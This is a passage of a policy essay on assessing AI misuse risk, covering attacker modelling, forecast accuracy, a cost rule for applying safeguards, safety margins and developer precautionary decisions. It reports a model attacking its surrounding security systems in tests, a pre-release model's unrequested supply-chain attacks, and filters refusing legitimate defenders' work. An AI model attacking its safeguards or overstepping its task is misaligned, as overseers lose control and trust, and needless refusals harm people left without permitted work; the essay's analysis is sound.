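The US National Research Council raised a more basic objection to this kind of modeling in 2008, when it reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment. The department had assigned fixed probabilities to terrorists' decisions, as an engineer would to a valve's failure. The Council objected that terrorists, unlike valves, choose what to do and adapt when defenders change their defenses.

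Suppose an attacker has two routes into a power company, one that works 12% of the time and one that works 8%. An analyst who assumes the attacker is equally likely to take either route puts the chance of success at 10%. The company then spends heavily on securing the first route and cuts its success rate to 2%. The analyst now calculates 5% and reports that the company has halved its risk. But an attacker who knew the odds would have taken the first route before and will take the second one now, so his chance of success has fallen from 12% to 8%. The analyst underestimated the risk both times and overestimated how much the spending reduced it.

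SaferAI's models partly address the Council's objection. The experts re-estimate the number of attackers and attempts at each level of AI ability, so they can allow for people who take up crime because it has become easier. Some steps also let an attacker choose among several techniques. But each scenario fixes the kind of attacker, target and attack in advance, and the defences never change. A gang that switches from large companies to small ones would have to appear in two separate scenarios, and the calculation does not move it from one to the other.

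In the safeguard model, attackers decide only when to give up. The number of attempts stays the same however easy the attack becomes, and nobody switches to a different AI system.

A simple improvement would be to calculate the odds of success for each route separately and assume that the attacker takes the best one. This is too pessimistic for the many attackers who don't know the odds. It is more reasonable for a state that can study its target for a year, or for AI agents that pool what they find, as in the July incident. The coin toss gives a low figure and the perfect choice gives a high one, so an analyst could report both and say which is closer for each type of attacker.

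### How past forecasts turned out

All these models depend on people's guesses about what AI can do and what attackers will do with it, so the accuracy of past guesses matters. The record is short and includes both overestimates and underestimates.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and successful forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most expected it after 2030. But in a comparison by the Institute and SecureBio, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already appeared to match such a team.

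That mistake affected the experts' estimates of risk. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once AI reached that level. Someone who used 0.3% because the ability was supposedly years away would have underestimated the risk by a factor of five, by the experts' own estimates.

The same pattern had appeared in the Institute's 2022 tournament. Forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

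Trend lines have also been too low. The UK AI Security Institute first estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months, and later shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. If AI can complete two-hour tasks today, the forecast for two years from now is 16-hour tasks with a doubling time of 8 months, and about 69-hour tasks with a doubling time of 4.7 months.

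Forecasts of what people would achieve with AI have been too high more often than too low, as in the laboratory trial with beginners. In a 2025 trial by METR, experts predicted that AI tools would cut the time experienced programmers needed for a task by nearly 40%, but the programmers took 19% longer with the tools.

| What people predicted | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches top virologists on a written test | Mostly after 2030 | Probably by April 2025 |
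| AI reaches gold standard in the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% to 8.6% chance | Reached in July 2025 |
| AI solves the UK institute's hardest cyber range in 2026 | Staff expected no success | Two models solved it |
| Beginners with AI complete the virus tasks | 27% | 5.2% |
| Experienced programmers save time with early-2025 AI | Nearly 40% | They took 19% longer |

The first three forecasts, about what AI can do by itself on a test, were too low, while the last two, about people using AI for practical work, were too high. Five cases can't establish a rule, particularly as surprising results get more attention than accurate forecasts. Both trials with people used AI systems from 2025, and later systems may help more. Still, a threat model needs both kinds of forecast, and an analyst shouldn't correct them in the same direction.

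Predictions about attackers have also been too high, as with the forecasts of mass-casualty terrorism after the Tokyo sarin attack. Trend lines can also give estimates that are too high, as Naam argued about METR's chart.

### Scoring what can be scored

Nobody can check the most important estimates this way. The two figures for an epidemic are 0.3% and 1.5% a year. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the lower figure is right and 86% if the higher one is, so ten quiet years would hardly help anyone decide between them. It would take about 250 quiet years to favour the lower figure by 20 to one, and by then neither the AI nor the attackers would resemble those the experts had in mind.

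An epidemic would be evidence against the lower figure, but one epidemic isn't enough to tell whether the true chance was 1.5% or 15%, and the estimate was meant to help prevent it.

Events on the way to a catastrophe happen more often, so people can score forecasts of them. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of

(forecast − result)²

where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose two analysts forecast 20 such events, and 14 happen. An analyst who gave each a 70% chance scores 0.21, and one who gave each a 30% chance scores 0.37. After one year of this, a developer would have some reason to trust one of them more.

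SaferAI suggests that researchers could score their estimates by publishing predictions before an uplift study begins and by comparing their models with security companies' records of attacks. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts that when AI can do every task in BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out many more attacks that both steal and lock a victim's data. SaferAI expects the rise to be large enough for security companies to see.

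A rise would still be hard to interpret, because AI systems and attacks are changing at the same time and criminals might attack more for reasons unrelated to AI. Finding no rise would be more informative, provided that the attackers had access to such a system and the defenders hadn't improved much.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, applies the same idea to terrorism. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out why. Stephen Casper and three co-authors at Harvard's Belfer Center examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to an attack. They end with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur.

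Predictions about how an attack will happen are easier to check than predictions about whether one will. We would learn little from one attack about whether a forecast of 1% a year was accurate, but it could show whether several claims about the attackers and their methods were right. The claims wouldn't be independent tests, because they all concern the same event. For example, learning that the attacker was a single hacker might settle several of them at once.

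Predictions about the first major attack can't be scored until one happens, but they become more useful if people also apply them to smaller events. Suppose someone predicts that the attackers will use an open-weight model with its refusals removed. Police could check which AI systems the suspects used in every plot they stopped. If 18 out of 20 groups had used a commercial service under false names, the prediction would look weak before anyone had been hurt, and developers would know to look harder at how they verify their customers.

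Foiled plots are an imperfect substitute, since the people who get caught may be less careful than those who succeed. Accurate estimates of intermediate events also don't guarantee an accurate estimate of the risk of catastrophe. An analyst could be right every year about how many gangs get into power companies' networks and still be badly wrong about whether any of them could keep the power off for weeks.

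## Deciding when a capability cannot be ruled out

A developer with a finished model has to decide whether to apply stronger safeguards before it can learn whether its risk estimate was right. Its tests often can't establish whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, so the developer may pay for safeguards nobody needs or leave a dangerous model without enough protection.

### Weighing the two mistakes

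Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. If the developer applies safeguards, there is a 1 − p chance that they are needless, and that mistake costs C_over. If it goes without them, there is a p chance that it needed them, and that mistake costs C_under. On average, going without safeguards is the more expensive choice when

p × C_under > (1 − p) × C_over

Rearranging this gives a simple rule, which is to apply the safeguards when

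p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

| Cost of needless safeguards compared with missing ones | Apply safeguards when p is above |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1 to 50 | 2% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |

A developer can therefore reasonably protect a model that it believes is probably harmless. If leaving a dangerous model unprotected would be 50 times as bad as protecting a harmless one, safeguards are worth having even when the chance that the model is dangerous is only 5%. They will be unnecessary 19 times out of 20, but that is the expected rate at 5%, so these false alarms don't show that the developer is bad at forecasting.

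The rule also determines how good a test has to be. In an earlier example, a model had a 30% chance of being dangerous and then failed a test that 90% of dangerous models would pass. That left a 4% chance that it was dangerous, twice the 2% cut-off, so the developer should apply the safeguards even though the model failed. For a failure to justify going without the safeguards, slightly more than 95% of dangerous models would have to pass the test.

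C_under is usually much smaller than the cost of a catastrophe, because most dangerous models won't cause one. Suppose safeguards cost $20 million a year in computing, staff and lost business. Without them, a model over the threshold would add a 1% yearly chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. Subtracting the $20 million saved on safeguards makes C_under $980 million, and the cut-off is 2%. Dividing the cost of the safeguards by the harm they would prevent gives the same answer more quickly.

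### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that safeguards prevent all of the harm and that the only choice is whether to have them. If they prevent only half of the $1 billion of harm, the cut-off doubles to 4%. The developer can also choose among several levels of protection. Suppose monitoring costs $2 million and prevents half the harm, while restricting the model to vetted customers costs another $50 million and prevents the other half. Monitoring is worthwhile if p is above 0.4%, and the restriction is worthwhile only if p is above 10%. With p at 5%, the developer should monitor the model but not restrict access to it.

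The rule also ignores what the developer might learn later. Suppose three more months of testing would settle whether the model is dangerous. Over those months, needless safeguards would waste $5 million, while a lack of necessary ones would cost $250 million in expected harm. For a hosted model, the cut-off is still 2%, because the developer can correct either mistake when the answer arrives. But a developer can't correct the mistake of publishing a dangerous model's weights. If people would go on using the copies for five years, the expected harm is $5 billion. Assuming that withholding the model costs the same $5 million, waiting is worthwhile if p is above 0.1%. This argument is weaker if three more months wouldn't settle anything, since the developer could then go on waiting indefinitely.

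People also disagree about the costs, partly because the costs fall on different people. The developer pays for most of the safeguards, and the public would suffer most of the harm from an attack. If the developer expects lawsuits and lost business to make it bear only a tenth of the harm, it will compare $20 million with $100 million and set its cut-off at 20%. At a 5% probability, it will release the model without safeguards, although society would be better off with them. A medical researcher who loses access to a useful model might object that $20 million is far too low for C_over.

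Even with these gaps, the rule clarifies what people disagree about. "We can't rule it out" could mean a 40% chance or a 0.4% chance, and those call for different decisions under most estimates of the downsides.

### Safety margins and the time between tests

One reason to leave a safety margin between the test result that triggers safeguards and the level thought dangerous is that models improve between tests. If the time horizon doubles every d months and the next test is m months away, it will grow by a factor of

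2^(m/d)

If the time horizon doubles every four months and tests are six months apart, it grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between tests. Suppose a developer considers a time horizon of 40 hours dangerous. The table shows the highest result at which it could safely wait until the next test.

| Months until the next test | Growth by then | Highest safe result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 34 hours |
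| 3 | 1.7 times | 24 hours |
| 6 | 2.8 times | 14 hours |
| 12 | 8 times | 5 hours |

If the developer also needs two months to put safeguards in place after a worrying result, a six-month gap becomes eight months, and the highest safe result falls to 10 hours. These figures assume steady growth, but a model that improves much faster than the trend, as Mythos Preview did on cyber tasks, could use up the whole margin at once.

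Most of this growth comes from new models and further training, so a developer can reduce the margin it needs by testing whenever something important changes instead of on fixed dates. In the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* asks developers to run lighter tests at "trigger points", which they can define by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, or which tools it can use.

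The margin needed for weak testing can be much larger than the margin needed for time. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, a larger token budget made the best models' time horizon about seven times as long, so a developer that tested with the small budget would need a sevenfold margin. Multiplying this by the 2.8-fold margin for a six-month gap would give a margin of about twentyfold, and any model with a measured horizon above two hours would trigger safeguards. Testing with the larger budget would be a much cheaper solution.

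The EU code requires a safety margin but doesn't specify its size. The margin has to be "appropriate" to the risk and allow for three kinds of uncertainty. First, the danger may grow after the assessment, for example because the model's capabilities improve. Second, the assessment may be wrong, and here the code cites under-elicitation and the accuracy of similar past assessments. Third, people or the model itself may get round the safeguards.

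The reference to past accuracy means developers can use the forecasting record described earlier to set their margins. If a developer underestimated its models' capabilities in its last three assessments, it should use a larger margin in the next one. Before releasing a model, a developer must also send the EU's AI Office a report that explains its margins and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The code doesn't require companies to express margins in a common unit, so two companies could still comply with very different margins, and outsiders couldn't easily compare them.

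Under the code, developers also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. If they can foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable, they have to act before they proceed, even if it is acceptable today.

### Four decisions made without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard, a set of protections against misuse and theft. Its policy required these protections unless Anthropic had shown that a model was "sufficiently far below" the biological and chemical threshold, so they applied even when it was unclear whether a model had reached it.

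Anthropic could show that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was below the capability threshold for stronger protections, but it could not show this for Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tests, and some outside testers said its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic also found that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. The company had decided to apply the stronger protections before it knew whether Opus 4 would need them, partly to practise using them. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model tested at the same time, did not come close to the threshold.

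Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 didn't need them. To limit disruption to users, it made the filters block only a narrow class of information, at first only about biological weapons, and let vetted organisations get exemptions. It accepted that the filters would still sometimes block legitimate requests.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it rated ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and use other tools, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without strong safeguards, according to Fortune (2025). NTI's *Risky Business* recommended the decision as an example to other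 developers.

OpenAI gave its first High rating in cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how the company decided. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It chose a test for each skill and a warning score for each test. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all three scores. Because the tests are easier than real attacks, OpenAI considers passing them necessary for a High rating but not proof that a model deserves one.

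If a model must pass every test to count as High, a developer is more likely to rule out a dangerous model by mistake. Suppose a High-level model passes each of three tests 90% of the time, independently. It will pass all three only 73% of the time. If the developer initially thought there was a 30% chance that the model was High, a failure on any test would still leave about a 10% chance, well above a 2% cut-off. OpenAI's rule is safe only if a dangerous model would almost never fail any of the tests. That is more plausible because the tests are easy. OpenAI's safety advisers and leadership also considered other evidence before they ruled out earlier models.

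The difference between a model that reaches the threshold and one that doesn't can be small. GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous model, fell short of a High rating because it lacked the required consistency. It scored 87% on the consistency test, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. The two models did equally well on professional hacking puzzles. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex system card* had already predicted that models would cross the threshold soon, which was a good reason to prepare safeguards before the scores required them.

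From 7 August 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as possibly Critical in cybersecurity, and it designated the model Critical 25 days later. OpenAI based the designation on stronger evidence than test scores. Astra had a perfect score on a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. While working on it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

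In this case the precaution proved justified. If OpenAI had waited for proof, Astra would have spent those 25 days under weaker controls.

OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough for release. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time when given a very hard task, and Astra never did. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute reported the unrequested supply-chain attacks by a pre-release version, described earlier. The two tests used different conditions, so their results don't contradict each other, but OpenAI's result couldn't rule out misbehaviour in other settings. A safety margin therefore has to cover safeguards as well as capabilities.

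### When nothing can be ruled out

Companies can use a rule like Anthropic's only while some models are clearly below the threshold. Zhang quotes Anthropic's February 2026 warning that a clear rule-out of the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime". If that happens, the company would have to give every new model the next level of protection, dangerous or not, and would have to stop if it didn't yet know how to provide that protection.

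A provisional rating can postpone this problem without solving it. After Anthropic released Opus 4, a reader of the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how treating a model as if it had reached ASL-3 differed from saying that it had. The reader also asked whether this distinction meant that Anthropic hadn't technically broken an earlier promise. A company that has promised to act once a model reaches a certain level should say whether "we can't rule it out" counts as reaching it.

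Anthropic's policy used to commit the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development when the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

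The argument for this change is serious. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month anyway, a pause by Anthropic prevents only about a month of harm, and the company loses customers and influence. In the cost rule, this lowers C_under and raises C_over, so the cut-off rises. But a rival can make the same argument about Anthropic. Each company may be right that stopping alone would achieve little, and then neither stops, though both might prefer that both did. The commitment also now depends on a judgement about who is ahead, which outsiders will find hard to check.

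A company can still pause without such a pledge. OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. But OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when it had done enough to restart, so others couldn't have counted on the pause in advance.

### The design basis threat

Nuclear regulators have had to make this kind of decision for decades. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes a design basis threat, which describes the attack that a power plant must be able to withstand, including the number of attackers, their weapons and vehicles, and whether they have inside help. The exact details are secret. A plant's owner has to prepare for that attack but isn't expected to fight off a foreign army, which is the government's job.

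The attacks of 11 September 2001 showed that terrorists could organise a larger and more complex operation than planners had assumed. In April 2003 the NRC revised the design basis threat to include more attackers, a wider range of weapons and larger vehicle bombs. It gave nuclear plants until October 2004 to comply, about three years after the attacks. If AI time horizons double every four months, they grow about 500-fold in three years, so an AI regulator that took as long would be writing rules for models that were long out of date.

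The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the revision in 2006. It found the process generally logical and well defined but criticized how the NRC had consulted the nuclear industry. The NRC's threat assessment staff had shown companies a draft, the companies had objected to some of the proposed weapons, and the staff had then changed some of their recommendations. The NRC said it made the changes because of further intelligence analysis. The GAO replied that the process made it look as if the NRC had based the changes on what the industry considered reasonable and feasible to defend against.

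The GAO also criticised the NRC's commissioners for having no explicit criteria for what a private security force could reasonably be expected to defend against. It recommended that they write some and that a different office collect the industry's comments.

The GAO accepted that cost could influence what the NRC required of plants, but it was concerned that cost might also influence the estimate of what terrorists could do. In the cost rule, that would mean lowering p because C_over was high. The temptation is stronger for an AI developer than it was for the NRC, because the same company estimates the threat, writes the threshold and pays for the safeguards. When Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in May 2026, outsiders couldn't tell how much the change reflected a better understanding of the threat and how much it reflected the cost of crossing the old threshold. A company could reduce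 such doubts by having one team record its estimate of p before another team works out what the safeguards would cost.

The comparison is limited because a regulator knows where the power plant is and roughly what attackers would have to do to it. The regulator also sets the same rules for every company, so a plant that spends more on guards doesn't lose customers to one that spends less. AI developers mostly write their own rules while competing with each other.

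### The case against pessimism

The strongest objection to acting on a 2% chance is that many things have a 2% chance of being dangerous. Since tests can rarely prove that a capability is absent, a developer that acts whenever it can't rule one out will end up restricting almost everything. Its warnings will also become less useful, because people won't be able to tell a real alarm from a routine one.

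The expected harm may also be much smaller than it looks. If criminals can already download a model that is nearly as good, the new model might add only a 0.1% yearly chance of the $100 billion attack instead of 1%. Safeguards would then prevent at most $100 million of harm, and the cut-off would rise from 2% to 20%. If the added harm is below $20 million, the safeguards aren't worth their cost even if the developer is certain that the model has crossed the threshold. A version of this argument appears in the European Commission's code, which exempts a developer from its rules on protecting a model from theft if people can already download a more capable one.

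Safeguards also have drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). If OpenAI monitored everything, monitoring would use about a sixth of its total computing, leaving less for research or customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may also mistakenly stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

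Even an accurate filter will stop many more honest users than criminals if criminals are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter stops 90% of malicious requests and only 0.5% of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, it will stop 90 malicious ones and about 5,000 legitimate ones, or roughly 55 legitimate ones for each malicious one.

Security staff are especially likely to be among those honest users because their work looks like an attack. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, its staff needed to send AI models large amounts of real attack code. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the commercial models blocked these requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The investigators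 switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers.

The safeguards therefore hindered the defenders during an attack by models running without such restrictions. Because of them, a customer also turned to a model that its developer can't monitor. SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, contrasts this with advice from OpenAI's finance chief, who told companies in October to use Western models for cybersecurity. Companies will find that advice hard to follow if the models refuse to help.

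Ben_N (2026) argues in *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk* that broad restrictions also concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone else less prepared. If developers keep using their best models internally while the public sees only weaker ones, outsiders have less chance to notice dangers and less time to adapt. The post describes how the US government used its export-control powers to restrict Claude Fable and Claude Mythos because of concerns about a jailbreak. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were American, so a pessimistic judgement about one weakness forced it to restrict access for everyone, including the majority who had nothing to do with the jailbreak.

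Ben_N would prefer to start with measures that block the physical route to harm, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, and to give defenders early access to new models. These measures would still work if a model turned out to be more dangerous than it appeared in testing. Ben_N would limit access broadly only as a last resort.

### How far the objections reach

Most of these arguments are about how to design safeguards and don't require a developer to wait for proof of danger. Hugging Face itself concludes that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to choose a capable model and test it on their own computers before an attack happens.

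Developers can also exempt defenders from some restrictions. Anthropic has offered exemptions to vetted users since it introduced ASL-3, and OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities before extending it to more defenders. The weakness of these schemes is that approval is slow. Hugging Face's attackers moved through its systems over a weekend, when few companies could have arranged an exemption. Defenders therefore need approval before an emergency, and small organisations are the least likely to have applied. A developer that includes this problem in C_over has a reason to speed up approval.

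The Hugging Face case also doesn't show that losing access did much damage, because GLM-5.2 was good enough for the investigators to finish quickly. For attacks that only the strongest models can analyse, there may be no such substitute, and refusals would do more damage.

Attackers can already download GLM-5.2, which supports the marginal-risk argument for models of about the same ability. It offers little support for releasing a much stronger model, such as Astra, without safeguards. An estimate of marginal risk should therefore compare the new model with one people can get, on the step where the attacker needs help. The developer also has to update the comparison, because a cut-off that was right in September may be too low by March.

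Critics are right to object that a company acting on "we can't rule it out" alone will end up restricting everything. The cost rule avoids this problem by setting a limit. If the cut-off is 2% and the evidence brings p down to 1%, the developer should go without the safeguards, even though it still can't rule out the danger. A company has to state a probability and a cut-off to use the rule this way, and none of the four precautionary decisions included either. Experts would disagree about the numbers, but stating them would at least let a critic argue that p was 0.5% or that the company had ignored the burden on hospitals.

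Developers can also measure the drawbacks of pessimism more easily than the harm from complacency. They can count the legitimate requests that a filter blocks, time the delays and add up the extra computing. Anthropic reported that it had greatly reduced false alarms between the research version of its filters and the released version. If a safeguard proves too burdensome, a company can narrow it within weeks. Nobody can measure the harm from a missing safeguard until an attack has happened, and it may be impossible to measure even then.

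This difference justifies some pessimism about hosted models, provided that companies remove safeguards they no longer need. A company that never removes a precaution can't defend a new one as temporary. The choice is harder for open-weight models, because withholding a model also keeps it from people like Hugging Face's investigators, who needed one they could run themselves. Ben_N suggests stricter thresholds for releasing weights than for offering a hosted service, without ruling out an eventual release. A developer could follow this advice by first hosting a model and giving defenders early access, then publishing the weights only after several months of use and further testing had brought p below the lower cut-off.
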